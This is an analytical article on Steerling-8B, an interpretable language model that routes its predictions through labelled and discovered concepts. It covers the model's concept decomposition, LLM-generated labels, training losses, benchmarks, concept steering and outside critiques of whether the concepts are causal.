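The known part $\hat{k}$ covers 33,732 concepts named before training. Each concept has a vector $K_i$ and a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from $h$. The discovered part $\hat{u}$ has the same form but covers 101,196 unlabeled concepts. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other two parts leave out.

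The output layer multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ to get a score for each token $y$, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the multiplication is linear, a token's score is the sum of the contributions from the three parts of $h$. Known concept $i$ contributes $k_i(K_i \cdot W_y)$.

Suppose $h = (3, 2)$ and the weights for the token "dessert" are $(1, 2)$, so the token's score is 7. The known concept "ice cream" has a score of 0.9 and the vector $(2, 0)$, so $\hat{k} = (1.8, 0)$. A discovered concept has a score of 0.8 and the vector $(0, 2)$, so $\hat{u} = (0, 1.6)$. The remainder is $(1.2, 0.4)$. The known concept contributes 1.8 to the token's score, the discovered concept contributes 3.2 and the remainder contributes 2.0, which add up to 7.

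### What the exact sum explains

The sum is exact whatever the concepts are. Replacing the vector for "ice cream" with the arbitrary vector $(1, -1)$ would change its contribution to −0.9 and raise the remainder's to 4.7, but the total would still be 7. For the same reason, removing the concept module from the finished model and passing $h$ straight to the output layer would not change the predictions. The module affects ordinary predictions only through its influence on training.

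*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter design without a remainder, in which only the concept vectors reached the output layer. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in models with 1.5 billion parameters, using HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage in which guessing would score 25 per cent. The version without a remainder scored about 31 per cent, against 36 per cent with one, so the company kept the remainder.

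The contributions faithfully describe how the output layer computes a token's score, but they don't explain how the 32 layers before it produced the concept scores. If the model completes "17 + 25 =" with "42", a large contribution from a concept about numbers would not show how it did the addition. In one of Guide Labs' examples, the model advises a user not to put all their savings into one stock. The top concepts for a passage of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe what the passage is about and how it addresses the reader, but not why the model gave this advice.

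An exact contribution also does not show that a concept's score measures what its name describes, which is a question of concept validity. Guide Labs similarly distinguishes causal from semantic faithfulness, and does not claim that the whole model is understandable. It acknowledges that leakage can make a concept's name an incomplete description even when the contribution is numerically correct.

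### Labels from language models

Language models supplied most of the domain knowledge. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, tag each chunk with topics, tone and purpose. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral Small named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added about 126 labels from fixed lists, most of them for tone and references to demographic groups. A much smaller model then learned to assign the labels and applied them to 11 billion chunks of training text.

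Mistral Small also judged the results, giving the labels assigned to new chunks an average relevance score of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present". Guide Labs counts a score of 2 as a success, although the judge's instructions define 2 as a weak or tangential connection. Human ratings of earlier stages were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small's, so the labels may be somewhat better than its scores suggest.

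People also checked the names in two tests. In the first, nine annotators saw lists, for 100 concepts, of words that were unusually common in chunks with a given label. They reported a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and an incoherent list in 17 per cent. In the second, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The automated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. These results are good evidence that the names suit the text they came from, but they don't show whether Steerling-8B's scores track the concepts.

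### Four losses

Training minimised the sum of four losses, all with equal weight.

- The language-modelling loss penalises the model for giving hidden tokens a low probability.
- The concept loss compares the known concepts' scores with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between $\hat{u}$ and what would remain of $h$ if the known concepts had exactly their labelled values. It trains the discovered concepts to represent what the labels miss.
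- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

The labels apply to whole chunks, so the concept loss first combines the scores $k_t$ of a concept for the individual tokens into a probability that it appears at least once:

$$k_{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_t).$$

If a chunk has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for "dessert", the combined probability is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. But a chunk of 150 tokens would reach 0.779 if every token had a score of 0.01. The loss therefore doesn't require the score to rise at the words about dessert, which matters because the explanations apply to particular tokens and short passages.

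To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the predicted concept scores with the labelled ones during training. The share of scores replaced fell from 100 to 50 per cent in the main training run and to zero in a shorter run that followed. In small models, letting the share fall to zero early did not affect capability, but it made the concept vectors match their names much less well (rated about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7).

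Training also randomly dropped the remainder, at a rate of 10 per cent in the main run and 30 per cent in the second, to discourage the model from relying on it. The second run limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts, which shortened the explanations.

### Capability

The main run used 1.2 trillion tokens and the second 150 billion, or 1.35 trillion in total. Guide Labs compared the resulting model with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks: five general ones, which test knowledge and common sense, and two in mathematics. The table gives a separate average for each group.

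| Model | Training compute | General | Mathematics | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 76.9 | 43.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 70.4 | 35.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from mathematics. The second run, which included extra mathematical text, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent. All six comparison models did better than Steerling-8B on the general benchmarks, but they also used more compute and different data, so the table can't show how much the concept module lowers performance.

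Guide Labs made a better comparison using smaller models, with about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, which it trained on the same data with and without the module. The module raised the loss slightly, and the gap did not grow with compute. However, the largest of these runs used only about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's compute, and there was no ordinary model of Steerling-8B's size to compare it with. Based on the trend for models with the module, Steerling-8B's expected loss was 2.61, but its actual loss was 2.72. The claim that the module's increase in loss stays small at 8 billion parameters is therefore plausible but relies on extrapolation.

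### How much passes through the concepts

To measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for, Guide Labs ignores the signs of the three contributions and calculates

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}.$$

On text held back from training, the average was 87.6 per cent, leaving 12.4 per cent for the remainder. The February announcement gave a figure of over 84 per cent and reported that deleting the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

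The figure can overstate the concepts' role because contributions may cancel. If the known part contributes 10, the discovered part −9 and the remainder 1, the figure is 95 per cent, although the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

More importantly, the measure combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much passes through the concepts named before training. The discovered concepts act as a large side channel. In small models, restricting their vectors to combinations of 256 basic directions lowered the measure from about 90 to 80 per cent, so they probably carry a substantial share. The technical report includes no randomised control in which the labels are shuffled among the chunks. With shuffled labels, much more might pass through the discovered concepts, which would keep the measure high.

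The February announcement gives an AUC of 0.962 for detecting the known concepts in text held back from training. With so many concepts, even a high AUC allows many errors. If the figure pools all concepts and chunks, about 1,280 absent concepts would on average score higher than a concept that is present, and the model uses only the top 32. The labels for this test presumably came from the same automated system as the training labels, so the high AUC may partly reflect the model copying that system's mistakes.

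Guide Labs also reports that interpretability improves with scale. In the smaller models, four measures improved with compute: concept detection, the independence of the known and discovered parts, the share passing through concepts, and the match between vectors and names. The trends explained only 50 to 73 per cent of the variation between models. Steerling-8B did somewhat worse than the trends predicted on the last two measures and better on independence.

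### Naming the discovered concepts

The discovered concepts have no names when training ends. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how to name one by multiplying its vector by the output weights and listing the tokens whose scores it raises most. For one concept these are British spellings, for another they are words for "you" in six languages, and a third concept is about broken Unicode characters.

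A language model rated most discovered concepts 7 to 8 out of 10 for crispness, about the same as the known concepts. The discovered concepts were less coherent on a measure calculated from Steerling-8B's own representations, typically scoring 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known concepts.

A name obtained this way describes a concept's effect on the output but not what activates the concept. For known concepts, the labels train the scores but not the vectors, so a concept's name may not describe its effect on the output. To check the vectors, Guide Labs had Mistral Small rate how well each known concept's name matches the tokens the concept makes more likely. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, between a partial match and a good one.

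### Turning concepts up and down

To strengthen a concept, a program adds the concept's vector to the hidden states in the later layers while the model generates text. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Guide Labs' technical report used 72 randomly chosen concepts and also compared this method with prompting, in which the prompt names and describes the concept. In both tests, Mistral models gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The harmonic mean of the two ratings is high only if both are high.

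| Test | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | None | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| February | Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| June, after the main run | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| June, after the main run | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| June, after the main run | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| June, after the second run | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

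After the main run, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced worse text, and prompting had the better harmonic mean. About a third of the concepts stayed inactive at every steering strength. Guide Labs says both problems arose because the model had been trained without added vectors.

The second run therefore included four short phases of practice. A program added a concept's vector at tokens related to the concept, and two further losses trained the model to raise that concept's score and to favour words typical of it. In a smaller experiment, this practice raised the concept rating slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244, and the quality rating more, from 0.989 to 1.139. Steering the final model worked about as well as prompting had worked before the second run. The technical report gives no prompting result for the final model, so it is unclear whether steering or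 prompting now works better.

The program turns a concept down by subtracting its vector from the hidden states and lowering the scores of the tokens that the concept raises. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes fixing harmful outputs by finding the concepts behind them and suppressing those concepts in this way.

### Do the concepts drive the predictions?

In a LessWrong post headed *Steerling-8B*, part of *simulus shortform*, simulus objects that the concept loss, which trains activations to match labels, could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This resembles the argument against relying on attributions after a penalty has shaped them. The architecture does not rule out this problem, because a score can match its label perfectly while the concept's vector has an unrelated effect.

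The steering results count against the strongest version of this objection, that the vectors have nothing to do with their names. If that were true, adding the vector for tenancy law would make text about tenancy no more likely. But steering raised the average concept rating from 0.033 to 1.072 before it had become a training target, so at least on average, the vectors have roughly the effects their names suggest.

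The objection is stronger for the one-third of concepts that did not respond to steering. Adding such a concept's vector left its score near zero, so the score did not track the vector. The model was later trained so that the scores would respond to steering, which makes that response weaker evidence about what the model does without steering.

As with parasite features, even successful steering doesn't show that the model normally relies on the concept. Guide Labs' method of suppression isn't a clear test either, because lowering the scores of words about tenancy would reduce talk of tenancy in any language model, whatever had caused it. A more informative test would be to remove a concept's vector from the earlier layers while the model processes ordinary text, leave the output scores alone, and compare the damage with that from removing an unrelated concept's vector.

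### Outside assessments

Independent evidence is scarce. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B alongside Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, and replaced Steerling-8B's predicted scores for known concepts with chosen values. It concludes that methods based on a model's internal workings cannot correct its errors, even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. This suggests that editing a concept is not enough to fix a mistake. However, the study describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, whereas Guide Labs classifies only about 8 per cent under medicine. Some medical errors may therefore have no matching concept to edit.

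Guide Labs has published the model's weights and the code for running it, but not the training code. Outside researchers can therefore test how the finished model responds when they remove or alter concepts. But to find out how much the content of the labels matters, they would have to write their own training code and train a comparable model with shuffled labels.
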